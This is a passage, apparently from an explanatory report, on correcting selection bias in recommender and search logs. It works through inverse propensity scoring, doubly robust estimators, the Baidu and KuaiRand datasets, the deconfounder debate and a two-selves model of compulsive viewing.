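This result casts some doubt on how well older simulations describe current platforms. Chaney and colleagues, Krauth and colleagues, and Burghardt and Lerman all used matrix factorization. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that if Netflix went back to that method, engagement would fall by 4% and viewing would become less diverse.

Weng and colleagues compared the same algorithm with and without retraining in simulation, but none of these three experiments made that comparison. The Google test is the best evidence from a live platform that a recommender can keep overlooking items people would like. There is less evidence from live platforms that retraining itself makes people's behaviour more alike.

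### Mistaking homogenized behaviour for shared values

A system that learned values from a homogenized log could overestimate how much people agree. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' choices became more alike while their tastes stayed as varied as at the start. The users the recommender served worst also tended to have logged choices most like those of their neighbours, so a system learning from the log could easily miss that they wanted something else.

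An empty restaurant in Weng and colleagues' simulation could look unwanted even if residents stopped going only because the system stopped suggesting it.

The recommender doesn't cause all of the similarity in users' behaviour. People share some tastes, and even an ideal recommender would lead them to some of the same items. Feedback can also make recommendations less alike, as it did in one of Krauth and colleagues' simulated worlds. A value learner therefore can't fix the problem by assuming that people are more varied than they appear by some standard amount. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms record information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour, which would help to separate its influence from users' preferences.

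## Can reweighting the records undo the selection?

If an analyst knows how likely a platform was to show each item to each person, they can use those probabilities to correct the log. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people answer a survey and they give each young person's answers more weight. The usual method is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which weights each record by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the log would contain that response. Joachims and colleagues credit it to statistical work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and by Rosenbaum and Rubin in 1983. The correction for feedback loops, CAFL, adapts IPS to systems that retrain.

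### Why the weights work

Suppose a platform has U users and I items, which makes U × I pairs of a user and an item. For each pair there is a number, δ, that the analyst wants to average. It might be 1 if the user would like the item and 0 if not. It might also be a model's loss, meaning the size of its error in predicting the user's rating. The true average is

true average = (sum of δ over all pairs) / (U × I)

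The log reveals δ for only some of the pairs. If P is a pair's propensity, the IPS estimate is

IPS estimate = (sum of δ / P over the observed pairs) / (U × I)

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments: Debiasing Learning and Evaluation*, give a short proof that this estimate is correct on average. A pair appears in the log with probability P and then adds δ / P to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore

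P × (δ / P) + (1 − P) × 0 = δ

Adding up these contributions and dividing by U × I gives the true average. The proof still holds if seeing one film makes a person more likely to see another, because it uses only the probability for each pair of person and film. But it requires the propensities to be correct and all above zero.

In the earlier example of the two clips, clip A's like rate was 47% in the log but 35% in the whole population. It got 10 likes from the 50 of 500 people of type 1 who saw it, and 225 from the 450 of 500 people of type 2. The propensities are 0.1 and 0.9, so the estimate is

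(10 / 0.1 + 225 / 0.9) / 1,000 = (100 + 250) / 1,000 = 35%

Everyone had a 50% chance of seeing clip B, so its 200 likes count as 400, or 40%. The corrected log ranks B above A, which is the true order.

A platform can also use propensities to estimate how a new recommendation rule would perform before trying it on users. It weights each response by the new rule's probability of showing the item divided by the old rule's. If the old rule showed a thriller to 5% of visitors and the new one would show it to 20%, each response to the thriller counts four times. Joachims and colleagues call this an offline A/B test.

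### The price of a small propensity

Each like from a type 1 viewer counts ten times in the estimate for clip A. If 15 of the 50 type 1 viewers happened to like the clip instead of 10, the estimate would rise from 35% to 40%, the same as for clip B. Chance variation among those 50 people would move the estimate by at least five percentage points, up or down, about 11% of the time.

More data reduces chance error. With a million people and the same propensities, the typical error would be about a thirtieth as large. Smaller propensities increase it. If the platform had shown the clip to only five people of type 1, each of their likes would count 100 times. About a third of the time, none of the five would like it, and the estimate would then be around 25%.

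A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of five, the ten likes from type 1 would count as 50 instead of 100. The cap halves the effect of chance among those viewers, but it also lowers the estimate to 30% on average. Joachims and colleagues describe this trade-off between chance error and systematic error as central to offline evaluation.

### When some people never saw the item

Now suppose the platform never showed clip A to anyone of type 1. The 225 likes from type 2 still count as 250, so the estimate is 25%. The true rate could be anything from 25%, if nobody of type 1 would like the clip, to 75%, if all of them would. Clip B's 40% falls within that range, so the log can't show which clip is more widely liked. The rate for the whole population is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. The data lack overlap, the condition that every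 relevant kind of person had some chance of seeing every relevant item.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) works out how large the resulting error is. IPS in effect gives a score of zero to items the platform never showed, whatever people would have gained or lost from them. The harm depends on the scale. In the paper's example, scores run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible score. A good recommendation rule has a true score of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad rule chooses never-shown items 60% of the time, and each has a true score of −1, IPS omits −0.6 and estimates the rule's score as −0.1. The two rules then look equally good, even with infinite data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same omission would give the unseen items the worst possible score.

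The researchers compared three remedies:

- The new system can avoid any item that the old one would never have shown in the same situation.
- A model can predict responses to unseen items from responses to similar ones.
- The developer can consider only rules that seldom choose unseen items.

The last of these worked particularly well in their experiments. It helps a platform avoid bad recommendations, but it is less useful for learning values, because it keeps the system away from the unknown cases without revealing what people of type 1 think of clip A. Only prediction gives an estimate of their opinion, and its accuracy depends on the model.

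### Tests with known answers

To check the method, Schnabel and colleagues needed to know every user's rating of every film. They started with 100,000 real ratings from the MovieLens site, used a model to fill in the rest for 944 users and 1,683 films, and adjusted the result to give a realistic mix of high and low ratings. They then hid about 95% of the ratings. Ratings of four or five stars were the most likely to stay visible. The chance fell by a factor of four for each star below four, so a one-star rating was 64 times less likely to stay visible than a five-star one.

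They used this log to assess two sets of predictions. Each set wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of films and was otherwise correct. The user's true rating was one star for the films the first set got wrong and four stars for those the second set got wrong, so the second set's mistakes were much smaller.

| True rating of the films wrongly given five stars | True average error, in stars | Uncorrected estimate | IPS estimate |
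|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four stars | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

On the uncorrected log, the worse predictions look about 16 times as accurate as the better ones, because the log contains hardly any of the one-star ratings that the worse predictions get wrong. The IPS estimates, averaged over 50 simulated logs, match the true errors.

In that test the researchers had set the propensities themselves. An analyst who has to estimate them will introduce some error. For example, if the analyst takes the propensity for type 1 to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the estimate for clip A falls to 30%, and if 0.05, it rises to 45%. Guessing too low therefore produces a larger error than guessing too high by the same factor. Schnabel and colleagues argue that estimated propensities need only be better than assuming that every rating was equally likely to appear. In their simulations,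 IPS never did worse than the uncorrected estimate, even with poor propensities.

They then turned to the Yahoo and Coat data. In the Yahoo data, 15,400 users rated songs of their own choosing, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. In the Coat data, 290 online workers looked for a coat in a simulated shop, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. The researchers trained models on the ratings of self-chosen items and tested them on the ratings of random items.

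| Data | Average squared error without correction | Average squared error with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (songs) | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coat (shopping) | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The error fell by 48% for Yahoo and 9% for Coat. One possible reason for the difference is how the researchers estimated the propensities. For Yahoo, they used the formula

P(rated, given r stars) = P(r stars, given rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

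The last term is the share of all songs, rated or not, that would get r stars. The researchers estimated it from 5% of the random ratings, which they left out of the test. The correction therefore used a small sample of the kind of data it was meant to predict. For Coat, they estimated propensities only from facts about the workers and the coats, such as the worker's age group, the coat's colour and whether the shop had promoted it.

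In both datasets the selection came largely from people choosing what to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey showing that people tend to rate items they like. A platform's choices about what to show can follow a different pattern, so reweighting that works on these ratings may not work on data from a feed.

A lower average error also doesn't guarantee better recommendations. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) retested IPS and other corrections on two widely used datasets, measuring how many of the items a user liked appeared among the top five recommendations. Some corrected models did worse on that measure than the same kind of model without a correction.

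### Self-normalized and doubly robust estimates

An ordinary IPS estimate can be impossible. Suppose everyone would like clip A, and chance leads the platform to show it to 60 people of type 1 instead of 50. The estimate is then (60 / 0.1 + 450 / 0.9) / 1,000, or 110%. The self-normalized version prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs:

self-normalized estimate = (sum of δ / P over the observed pairs) / (sum of 1 / P over the observed pairs)

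Here it gives 1,100 / 1,100, or 100%. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed responses, and it often varies less from sample to sample. But it has a small systematic error, which Schnabel and colleagues found to be negligible in their test.

The doubly robust version adds a model that predicts the response of every pair, including those missing from the log. If m is the model's prediction, and O is 1 for an observed pair and 0 for any other, the formula is

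doubly robust estimate = (sum over all pairs of [m + O × (δ − m) / P]) / (U × I)

The estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses IPS only to correct their errors. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of type 1 and 50% of type 2 would like clip A, a total of 400 people. It predicted 15 likes among the 50 type 1 viewers, but only 10 of them liked the clip. IPS counts each of the five missing likes ten times, which lowers the total by 50 to the correct 350.

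As *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) explains, the result is correct on average if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate. If both are wrong, the error for each pair is

(P used − true P) / P used × (δ − m)

This is a product, so two small errors give a very small one, but two large errors can make the method worse than plain IPS. For example, if the analyst uses a propensity of 0.2 for type 1 and the model predicts that 60% of that type would like clip A, the doubly robust estimate is 45%, while plain IPS gives 30%.

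The table shows each method applied to clip A, whose true rate is 35% throughout. The doubly robust row uses the model that predicts 30% for type 1.

| Method | Correct propensities | Analyst uses 0.2 for type 1 | Type 1 never saw the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| IPS | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Self-normalized IPS | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Doubly robust | 35% | 37.5% | 40% |

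The last column shows what each method assumes when there is no overlap. IPS treats people of type 1 as if none of them would like the clip, and the self-normalized version treats them as if they were like type 2. The doubly robust version relies entirely on the model's prediction for them. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) point out in *StableDR* that such a model learns from the pairs in the log and must extrapolate to the others, which may be quite different.

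They also show that the possible error of both IPS and the doubly robust estimate grows without limit as the propensities used approach zero. Their method adjusts the propensities so that a self-normalized estimate becomes doubly robust in large samples. This keeps the error bounded even when some propensities are tiny, and it beat earlier methods on two real datasets. The method still needs either accurate propensities or accurate predictions to be correct.

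### Results from real search logs

Most tests of these corrections for search engines have used simulated clicks. The Chinese search company Baidu made a more realistic test possible by releasing records of more than 1.2 billion searches from April 2022. For about 7,000 other sampled queries, experts rated each result's relevance from 0 to 4.

On a search page, the propensity is usually the probability that a user notices a given place in the list. In the earlier example of the top and fifth places, dividing the click rates of 8% and 6% by their propensities recovers 10% and 30%, the items' real appeal to people who notice them. Researchers can estimate how often users notice each place by comparing clicks on the same result when it appears in different places.

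The team that released the data reported that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024), Hager, Deffayet and colleagues suspected a problem with that test because even a random order scored higher than every trained model. The original team had also used ready-made figures for the effect of position instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues removed placeholder entries, estimated the effect of position in four ways, and trained new models on about 1.8 million search sessions.

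They scored each model by adding up the experts' ratings of its top ten results, counting lower-ranked results less. A random order scored 6.69. The table shows two ways of training a model, both using the same description of each document.

| What the model learns from | Raw clicks | Clicks with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| The whole list of results | 7.84 | 7.89 |

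IPS lowered one score and barely raised the other, and the choice of training method mattered more than the correction. IPS did worse when the researchers used it while training a full language model to rank documents. The score fell from 8.48 to 7.45 for whole lists and from 7.25 to 6.30 for separate results, and 6.30 is below the score of a random order. BM25, a 1990s formula that matches the words in a query to those in a document, used no clicks and scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

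The corrected models that learned from separate results did all predict clicks better than the uncorrected one. The four estimates of the position effect also broadly agreed, and all showed that users paid much more attention to the top of the page. The researchers therefore doubt that the corrections failed because there was no position effect to correct.

They consider several other explanations. Users' behaviour may depend on more than whether they notice a result and find it relevant. The models learned from the top ten results for each query, but the experts also rated results from much further down. Baidu's ranking may already have been so good that the models could learn little from its clicks. Or the experts and the users may have wanted different things. That last possibility limits what we can conclude from the test about value learning, since a method could recover users' preferences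 accurately and still score badly against ratings from experts who don't share them.

Two later studies used the same source. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024) tested a correction common in industry, which trains one network to predict relevance from a document's content and another to predict the effect of its position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order, a model trained on raw clicks scored 0.366 and the corrected model scored 0.375, a small but statistically significant gain. Two adjustments meant to stop the position network from absorbing information about relevance removed most or all of that gain, with scores of 0.369 and 0.366. A model trained on a much smaller set of expert ratings scored 0.539.

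Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, argue that the usual propensities leave out an important habit of users, who may ignore a good result even after noticing it. About two-thirds of the sessions with clicks had only one, presumably because many users stop once they have found what they need. The researchers added a second weight for how likely a whole page was to get a click.

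| Method | Score against expert ratings |
|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.4948 |
| IPS for position | 0.4925 |
| Weights for position and for the whole page | 0.5020 |

The new method's advantage over raw clicks is statistically significant but small, and it disappeared for the most common searches. Two of the six authors work at Baidu. One of the adjustments that had not helped de Haan and Hager raised the score slightly here, to 0.4983, which suggests that the benefit depends on the training method and the sample. All of this evidence comes from one search engine, but it is much weaker than expected from the results on the Yahoo songs.

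### Platforms that always show their top choice

If a feed always shows each person the item with the highest predicted score, every propensity is either one or zero. Records of the items it showed get a weight of one, which leaves them unchanged, and the other items have no records to reweight. IPS with the correct propensities would therefore give the same result as adding up the raw records. An analyst could get different weights by estimating the propensities with a model, but the differences would come from the model's errors or from treating similar people as interchangeable.

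Search pages have a related problem. Suppose an engine always lists result X first and result Y second, and users click on X 20% of the time and Y 10% of the time. X may be twice as relevant, or the two may be equally relevant and the second position may get half as much attention. Both explanations fit the log exactly. If the engine sometimes swapped the two, an analyst could check whether X's click rate fell to 10% in the second position.

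*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that when a model has a separate relevance score for each result, recovering the effect of position takes only enough swapping to link all the positions together. One document that appears in positions 1 and 2 and another that appears in positions 2 and 3 link the first three, so no document has to appear in every position. In a simulation with a million search sessions, the model could not recover the effect of position when the order never changed, but it did so at every level of random reordering tested.

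Similar documents can sometimes replace swaps. If two near-identical pages appear in different positions, a model can compare them almost as if they were one page that had moved. In the simulation this worked even with a fixed order, provided the model had the right form and all the relevant facts. When the old ranking system used 136 facts about each document and the new model had only 100 of them, the new model's estimates of the position effect were wrong. The error grew as the old system randomized less. The engineers in the news app example made the same mistake when they left out readers' interest in sport.

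Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also tried reweighting each record by the probability that the old system would put that document in that place. The weights reduced the old system's influence when it had randomized the order at least some of the time, but made no difference when the order was fixed. Some error remained in both cases because the model was still wrong.

A platform could create usable propensities by randomizing some of its choices and logging the probabilities, though users would see some worse recommendations. Without randomization, an analyst has to rely on whatever variation the log contains. In the Baidu data, the same result appeared in different positions for the same query, but Hager, Deffayet and colleagues think the system probably moved it because of information missing from the log. If so, their four estimates of the position effect could agree but share an error.

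## What can be done when the reason for the selection was not recorded?

Baidu may have moved its search results based on information missing from the log it released, and researchers using other platforms' data face the same problem. As Merkov and colleagues point out, a company that runs its own recommender has all the information behind each recommendation, so in principle it can adjust for all of it. Outsiders have only what the company released. X, for example, published much of its code, but not all the models and settings behind its ranking.

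Even the company does not know some of the reasons, because people search, browse and decide what to rate based on moods and interests that no system records.

### A correction that passes its checks

Analysts who don't know the propensities often estimate them from the log. The simplest estimate is the share of all recommendations that went to each item, which assumes that the item was equally likely to reach every user. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) examines the case where the platform chose recommendations using a fact about users that the log leaves out.

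In their example, a system recommends either a niche item or a general item. Everyone in a certain group likes the niche item, and nobody else does. The general item is liked by 70% of people in the group and 70% of people outside it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users belong to the group, and the system picks the more suitable item for each user 90% of the time.

| | Shown to the group | Shown to others | Likes | Like rate using true propensities | Like rate using estimated propensities |
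|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche item | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50% | 90% |
| General item | 50 | 450 | 350 | 70% | 70% |

The system showed each item 500 times, so an analyst who can't see the groups estimates every propensity as 0.5. Inverse propensity scoring then counts each like twice, which turns the niche item's 450 likes into an estimated 900 per 1,000 people. The true propensity for members of the group was 0.9, so the correct estimate is 450 / 0.9 = 500 likes, or 50%. The error leads the analyst to pick the wrong item, and more data would not correct it.

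The error is the average over all records of

response × (1 / estimated propensity − 1 / true propensity)

For the niche item, each of the 450 likes adds about 0.89 to the error, so the estimate is 400 likes too high. But the analyst can't calculate this error, because the formula includes the true propensity, which the analyst doesn't know.

Standard checks don't reveal the problem. One compares the propensities with how often each item appeared in the log, and the two match because the analyst calculated the propensities from those frequencies. Another checks that the weights average 1. To evaluate a rule that always shows the niche item, the analyst gives 500 records a weight of 2 and the other 500 a weight of 0, so the average is 1. Jeunen and London prove that any new rule passes this check when the propensities come from the log's frequencies. Self-normalized estimates have the same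 error.

Simulations with two million records each confirmed the effect. The estimate picked the right item only when the old system chose fairly randomly. In the example with two equal groups, the old system would have to pick the less suitable item more than 30% of the time for the estimate to pick the right one.

### A substitute for the missing factor

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, tried to recover the missing factor from the exposures themselves. If people who watch one western tend to watch others, a common cause such as a favourite director or the films available in their area may explain the pattern. The same cause may also affect their ratings. The researchers applied a general method called the deconfounder, which Yixin Wang and David Blei had proposed earlier that year. It works in four steps:

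1. List which films each user has rated, and treat those films as the user's exposures.
2. Fit a model of the exposures. The model describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A user with 0.5 and 0.1 and a film with 0.4 and 0.2 get an expected exposure of 0.22, or roughly a 20% chance that the user has rated the film.
3. Fit a model of the ratings that includes expected exposure as a substitute for the missing confounder.
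4. Use the second model to predict how each user would rate every film they haven't seen, and recommend the films with the highest predictions.

The formula in the third step is

rating = (match between user and film) × exposure + (user's coefficient) × (expected exposure) + noise

where exposure is 1 if the user rated the film and 0 if not. The coefficient captures how strongly a user's ratings go along with the chance of exposure.

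In the researchers' example, a film enthusiast mostly watches westerns but has enjoyed two Korean dramas, although films in other languages are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. The deconfounded recommender gives them more weight because she was unlikely to come across them and liked both.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the random ratings in the Yahoo and Coat data. The table shows the average squared error for users in the training data, with three types of rating model.

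| Rating model | Data | No correction | IPS | Deconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Yahoo | 1.963 | 1.893 | 1.768 |
| Probabilistic | Coat | 1.422 | 1.358 | 1.341 |
| Poisson | Yahoo | 1.539 | 1.513 | 1.447 |
| Poisson | Coat | 1.657 | 1.631 | 1.657 |
| Weighted | Yahoo | 2.047 | 1.845 | 1.658 |
| Weighted | Coat | 1.658 | 1.612 | 1.569 |

The researchers repeated the six comparisons for new users. The method had a lower error than the uncorrected model in 10 of the 12 comparisons in total, tied in one and did worse in one. It also ranked items better than both alternatives in every comparison. Because the test items were chosen at random, these results are good evidence that the method improved predictions on these two datasets.

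The comparison with IPS is less convincing. Wang and colleagues took the propensities for IPS from the formula that Schnabel and colleagues had used to hide ratings in a simulation. Schnabel and colleagues had reduced the error to 0.989 by estimating propensities partly from Yahoo's random ratings. The deconfounded recommender's advantage is that it needs neither random ratings nor facts about the users and items.

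### The dispute over the deconfounder

Wang and colleagues prove that their method gives unbiased estimates under two main conditions. There must be no hidden factor that affects exposure to only one item, and the number of items must grow without limit. The first condition would fail if a user's cousin directed a film, because the family tie would affect whether she watches that film and how she rates it, but not what else she watches.

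In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) argues that exposures can't in general replace a missing confounder, however much they reveal about it. Suppose 100 people have the same viewing record, and an exposure model correctly estimates that 40 of them are fans of a genre but can't tell which ones. If 50 of the 100 liked what they saw, anywhere from none to 40 of those 50 could be fans. If fans make up 70% of the population, the like rate for the whole population could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

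If everyone's type can instead be inferred exactly from their exposures, fans and other people must have watched different sets of films. No fan in the data then has a non-fan's viewing record, so there is no overlap.

D'Amour proves that in both cases the effect of a whole set of exposures can be identified only if there was no confounding or the analyst assumes a particular mathematical form for the responses. Some simple forms are not enough. In one example where every relationship is a straight line, the data are equally consistent with effects in the wrong direction and effects nearly twice the true size. Adding more exposures doesn't narrow the range. Wang and colleagues reply that this result does not contradict theirs, because they estimate the effect of one film at a time and make different assumptions.

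In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) say that the general deconfounder method has "foundational errors". The method looks for a variable that explains why exposures occur together, but they argue that this variable need not account for the confounding. For example, people who enrol in one social programme may hear about another through it. A variable that explains why people enrol in both may then capture part of the first programme's effect, and adjusting for it would remove that part from the estimate.

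In their reply in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) maintain that the premise is correct. They argue that a large number of exposures can determine the substitute exactly, and that such a substitute can't contain a factor tied to only one exposure. Ogburn and colleagues answer that a variable calculated from the exposures can't be a confounder in the usual sense. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) restates the central claim as a plain statement about probabilities and concludes that it does not follow from its assumptions.

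Wang and Blei agree with their critics that the method requires assumptions, that it makes estimates less precise, and that analysts should not use it when one exposure causes another. Recommenders routinely create such links, because someone who watches one Korean drama is likely to get recommendations for more. The method is therefore harder to justify for a personalized feed than for the Yahoo and Coat data, where people chose items largely for themselves.

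One of the two alternatives D'Amour suggests is to collect proxy variables, which reflect the hidden factor but have no causal link to the exposures or the response. In his simulation with 15,000 records, a minor technical setting could move the estimate anywhere within the range that fitted the data. Adding two proxies nearly eliminated this problem, although the estimates still varied a good deal from run to run. *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops a related idea, using some exposures as proxies to estimate the effects of others.

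The other alternative is sensitivity analysis, which reports the whole range of answers that fit the data, such as 25% to 75% in the example of the fans. In a later *Comment* (2019), D'Amour still rejects the deconfounder for getting a single estimate but calls it an important contribution that could lead to better sensitivity analysis.

### Separating position from relevance

A log can also leave the answer open when it records the factor in question. Search logs usually show where each result appeared, but if the order never changes, an analyst can't separate the effect of position from relevance, as in the earlier example of results X and Y. Two-tower models, which use one network for position and another for relevance, usually add the two outputs:

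log-odds of a click = effect of position + relevance of result

If each result has its own relevance score, data from a single fixed rule can't separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance. The rule always puts a given result for a given query in the same position, so the model can add any amount to the effect of the second position and subtract the same amount from the relevance of every result that appears only there, without changing any prediction.

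Swaps help because a result's relevance score must then fit every position where the result appears. Hager and colleagues show that once swaps link all the positions, the model can determine everything except a constant, since adding 1 to every position effect and subtracting 1 from every relevance score changes no prediction. Analysts usually fix the constant by setting the effect of the first position to zero.

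Comparing similar results in different positions can replace swaps, provided that small differences between pages don't cause sudden jumps in estimated relevance. Similar pages are harder to find when a model uses more facts, but using fewer may leave out something the old system used to rank the results.

Adding other influences on attention makes the task harder because the data must link every combination of them. Five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations.

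Once everything is linked, the logging policy does no further harm if the model can represent users' real behaviour. If it can't, the estimates may be wrong whenever the model's errors are correlated with where the system placed the results. In Hager and colleagues' simulations, the bias was just as strong when the old system put the most relevant results last, so it came from the unequal placement, not the quality of the ranking.

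### Random videos in a real feed

A platform can avoid these difficulties by choosing some items at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou did this for about two weeks in April and May 2022. The researchers sampled videos and removed advertisements and other spam, leaving a pool of 7,583. Whenever the system prepared a list of recommendations for a selected user, it had a fixed probability of replacing one video with a random one from the pool. Users did not know about the replacements.

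The researchers started with over 200,000 users and kept the 27,285 who had been shown at least ten random videos. The dataset contains 1,186,059 random showings, an average of about 43 per user and 156 per video. For each showing, it records 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time. It also includes about 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same users over a month.

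Earlier datasets with random items were smaller, covered fewer items or did not identify users:

| Dataset | Random showings or ratings | Items | Identifies users? | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4,640 | 300 | Yes | Ratings |
| Yahoo songs | 54,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Ratings |
| KuaiRand | 1,186,059 | 7,583 | Yes | 12 kinds |
| Open Bandit | 2,691,861 | 80 | No | Clicks |
| Yahoo news | 45,811,883 | 271 | No | Clicks |

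In KuaiRand, nothing about a user affected which random video the system inserted, so no hidden factor can explain both the choice of video and the response. Every video in the pool had the same chance of appearing. Researchers can train a model on the ordinary recommendations, apply any of the corrections described so far, and check its predictions against the random showings. Because the data include user identifiers and times, researchers can also test models that learn from a person's history.

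Several features of the dataset limit what researchers can conclude from it:

- The pool is tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the ordinary log. Responses to it can't show what people would think of videos outside it, including any the researchers filtered out.
- People who use the app often get more chances to see random videos, so the requirement of at least ten probably favoured heavy users. The results may not apply to people who open the app occasionally.
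- With about 43 random videos per user, the dataset can support good estimates of a video's average appeal but says much less about one person's taste across thousands of videos.
- Each random video appeared among personalized ones, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a feed that was different throughout, or how their interests would develop over months.

Gao and colleagues also withheld the probability of a replacement to protect Kuaishou's commercial strategy. Outsiders can still treat the random showings as a fair sample of the pool, but they can't calculate the propensities for the feed as a whole.

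### What random exposure costs

Random exposure shows users less suitable items. If randomness caused the whole gap that Zhang and colleagues found between random and ordinary videos in the KuaiRand logs, replacing one video in 100 with a random one would reduce the average share watched from 34% to about 33.8%. That loss is small for each user but adds up across the app's more than 300 million daily users. Replacing so few videos would also produce data slowly, since someone who watched 50 videos a day would see a random one only every other day on average.

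Experiments with live users take platforms time and money and can reduce engagement. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, add that such experiments can be technically difficult or raise ethical objections, and that outside investigators may have no power to run them. Telling people which videos were chosen at random could change how they respond, but experimenting on them without their knowledge is an ethical problem.

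Platforms may recover some of what they lose by making random recommendations if the resulting data improves their other recommendations enough, as it did in Burghardt and Lerman's simulations.

### Using the platform's own changes over time

If nobody can randomize, an analyst may be able to use events that the platform did not cause. The Amazon study used sudden surges in visits for this purpose. Cheng and colleagues propose a more general method for measuring the "steerability of consumption", meaning how much a platform's actions change what people consume. They describe the platform and its users with two equations:

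consumption now = f(previous consumption) + g(previous recommendations) + shock

recommendations now = h(consumption now) + r(previous recommendations)

The analyst wants to know g, the effect of recommendations. The shock represents outside events, such as a rise in Bitcoin's price that leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos.

The platform may follow a fixed rule with no randomness, which would normally rule out any comparison between users with the same history. Cheng and colleagues solve this problem by using two shocks in a row. In an invented example, the platform sets this week's number of recommendations in a category to half the hours a user watched this week plus half the number of recommendations from last week. Ana and Ben each got four recommendations two weeks ago.

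| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hours watched last week, after the first shock | 12 | 4 |
| Recommendations last week | 8 | 4 |
| Hours watched this week, after the second shock | 6 | 6 |
| Recommendations this week | 7 | 5 |

Ana and Ben watched the same amount this week, but Ana got two more recommendations because the first shock still affects what the platform shows her. If people like Ana watch an hour more next week on average than people like Ben, the two extra recommendations caused the difference. The second shock matters because it brings users with different pasts to the same level of consumption. Cheng and colleagues prove that two shocks are enough under their assumptions and that one generally is not. One shock can be enough if every relationship is linear and the analyst has a longer record.

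The assumptions are demanding:

- Consumption and recommendations depend directly only on the period just before, so the data for each period must include any lasting habits or interests that matter.
- The effects of past consumption and past recommendations add together, and they stay the same over time.
- Shocks in different periods are independent of one another. A trend that lasts for weeks would violate this condition unless the data include it.
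- The shocks are varied enough to produce any level of consumption.
- The platform responds to changes in consumption, for example by recommending more videos in a category when people watch more of them.

The method still requires a record of what the platform recommended and of any confounders, such as the popularity of a competitor, but it doesn't require the platform's choices to be random.

Cheng and colleagues had no platform data, so they ran their test on avocado prices and sales in US regions from 2015 to 2018, with price in place of the platform's action. When they considered only one previous period of sales, high and low prices both occurred after every kind of sales history. With nine periods, 73 of the 145 histories in the data were never followed by a high price, so the effects of high and low prices could not be compared for those histories. This supports the claim that a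 shorter history makes overlap easier to achieve, but it does not show that one period is enough to describe how people use a recommender. The estimates also cannot be checked for accuracy, because the true effect of avocado prices is unknown.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the analyst needs | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated propensities | Every fact that affected both exposure and response | The estimates are accurate, and everyone had some chance of seeing each item |
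| Deconfounded recommender | Ratings and a record of exposures to many items | No hidden factor affects exposure to only one item, and exposures don't cause one another |
| Two-tower model | Clicks and positions, with swaps or similar results linking the positions | The model can represent how users really click |
| Random insertion | A platform's cooperation and a label for each random showing | The users and items in the experiment represent the ones of interest |
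| Changes over time | Consumption, recommendations and confounders over several periods | Shocks are independent, effects add together, and the platform responds to its users |

Only random insertion guarantees that the selection had no hidden reasons. Most of the other approaches rely on assumptions about users or the platform that an outsider can't fully check from the log. But researchers can use even a small random sample to test whether a correction improves predictions for the people and items in it, as was done for the deconfounded recommender with the 4,640 random ratings in the Coat data. A platform that won't randomize much of its feed could still help outsiders by releasing a few thousand random showings, labelled as random, with its ordinary log.

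## Would random exposure reveal what people value?

Suppose a platform chose every item for every user at random. No hidden reason could then explain who saw what, and everyone would have some chance of seeing everything. But people would still sometimes click on things they don't value, and the recommendations they saw before the randomization may have changed what they value.

### When people watch more than they want

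*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. The paper models a platform whose operators sincerely want to make users happy but can observe only how long users stay.

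Each user in the model has two "selves". If the impulsive self likes the current item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may prolong the visit. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
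- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The totals for a visit are

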